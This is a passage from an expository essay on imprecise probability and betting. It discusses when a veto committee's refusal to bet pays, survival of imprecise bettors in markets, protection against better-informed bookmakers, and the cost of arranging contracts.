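Refusing a bet was useful when bets were limited, because the player could save its turn for a price further from its estimate. Refusing had no such benefit when the players could bet on every toss. The cautious player also did badly in very short games, where its range had little time to narrow.

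But Kyburg and Teng handicapped the sharp player by making it save its bets for the last tosses and then accept whatever prices came up. A sharp player who waited for extreme prices would have done better, so the result supports betting selectively but doesn't show that a range beats an exact estimate.

Over longer periods, bettors can learn from their results. In simulations in *Markets with Heterogeneous Agents* (2025), a Bayesian bettor who had ruled out the true probabilities from the start sometimes did well early on, then lost its share of the market. Two Bayesian bettors who had both allowed for the true probabilities could coexist. *Absolute and Relative Ambiguity Attitudes* (2024) cites a 2015 result by Guerdjikova and Sciubba that some imprecise bettors, those who mind unknown probabilities less as they grow richer, can also survive in markets full of expected utility maximizers.

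Imprecision is a more serious handicap if it prevents learning. Some sets of priors are so wide that the range of credences hardly moves however much evidence arrives, which philosophers call inertia. A committee with this problem would keep missing gains that a better-informed one would take. BSPS's *Ambiguous Decisions in Bayesianism and Imprecise Probability* describes simulations in which the conflict between representing uncertainty fully and deciding well went far beyond inertia.

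### When refusing bets pays

Dow and Werlang (1992), in *Uncertainty Aversion, Risk Aversion, and the Optimal Choice of Portfolio*, study how an investor who dislikes unknown probabilities divides money between a safe asset and an uncertain one. They find a range of prices at which the investor neither buys the uncertain asset nor sells it short (bets on its price falling), whereas standard expected utility theory predicts only one such price. This range resembles the veto committee's gap between 10 and 80 cents.

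Dow and Werlang attribute the range to the investor's attitude to uncertainty, but it can also protect the investor against people who know more. Suppose a bookmaker knows tomorrow's weather and offers only the bet that will lose, which is Bet A before a rainy day and Bet B before a dry one. High loses $10 on every dry day, Low loses $10 on every rainy day, and a bettor at 50% loses $10 every day, while the veto committee loses nothing.

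The agreement to take whichever single bet is offered was worth $2.50 when a coin decided which one it would be, but now it loses the committee $10 a day. The contract to take both bets still earns $5, but only if the bookmaker has to offer both. If he could leave after the committee accepted Bet A, he would do so before every rainy day.

The veto rule doesn't fully protect the committee. A bookmaker who knows tomorrow will be dry can sell the committee a $1 ticket on H for 9 cents, and one who knows it will rain can buy a ticket from the committee for 81 cents. But the committee can never lose more than 10 cents on a ticket it buys or 20 cents on one it sells, whereas a bettor who gives H a 50% chance can lose nearly 50 cents either way.

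A bettor with a sharp credence can get better protection by treating the offer as evidence. If High realized that the bookmaker offers Bet B only before dry days, it would lower its credence in rain and refuse the bet. The no-trade theorems rest on the same reasoning, but *Data as Commodity* (2025) points out that people who don't realize that others know more can still accept losing bets. The veto rule is therefore most useful to a committee that can't tell what the other side knows.

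### The cost of making a deal

Bargaining and enforcement costs reduce the pressure to sign contracts. If the contract for Bets A and B costs $20 to write and enforce, and gains the committee $5 each time the bookmaker visits, the committee needs more than four visits to make a profit. A committee that rarely sees such offers does better to keep its vetoes and forgo the gains.

However, the cost of arranging internal bets is a poor safeguard against them. If Low sells High a $1 ticket at 45 cents, each expects to gain 35 cents and, if neither minds the risk, would pay almost that much to arrange the sale. Together they might spend nearly 70 cents on a bet that adds nothing to their combined wealth. This can happen when members have separate accounts, because each may pay for a gain that can come only from the other. Members who share a fund won't pay more for a contract than they expect it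 to earn the fund.

How strongly competition pushes a committee to sign a contract also depends on what it takes to survive. The veto committee can survive indefinitely if it only has to avoid losing money on bets. If it also has to pay $1 a day in rent, it will eventually go broke, while a rival that collects $5 a day from the same bookmaker survives. Competition can then favor committees with contracts even if no veto committee ever changes its rules, much as a designer might choose an agent's preferences before it starts trading. The surviving committees only need to have agreed to take both bets, so their members may still disagree about the rain.
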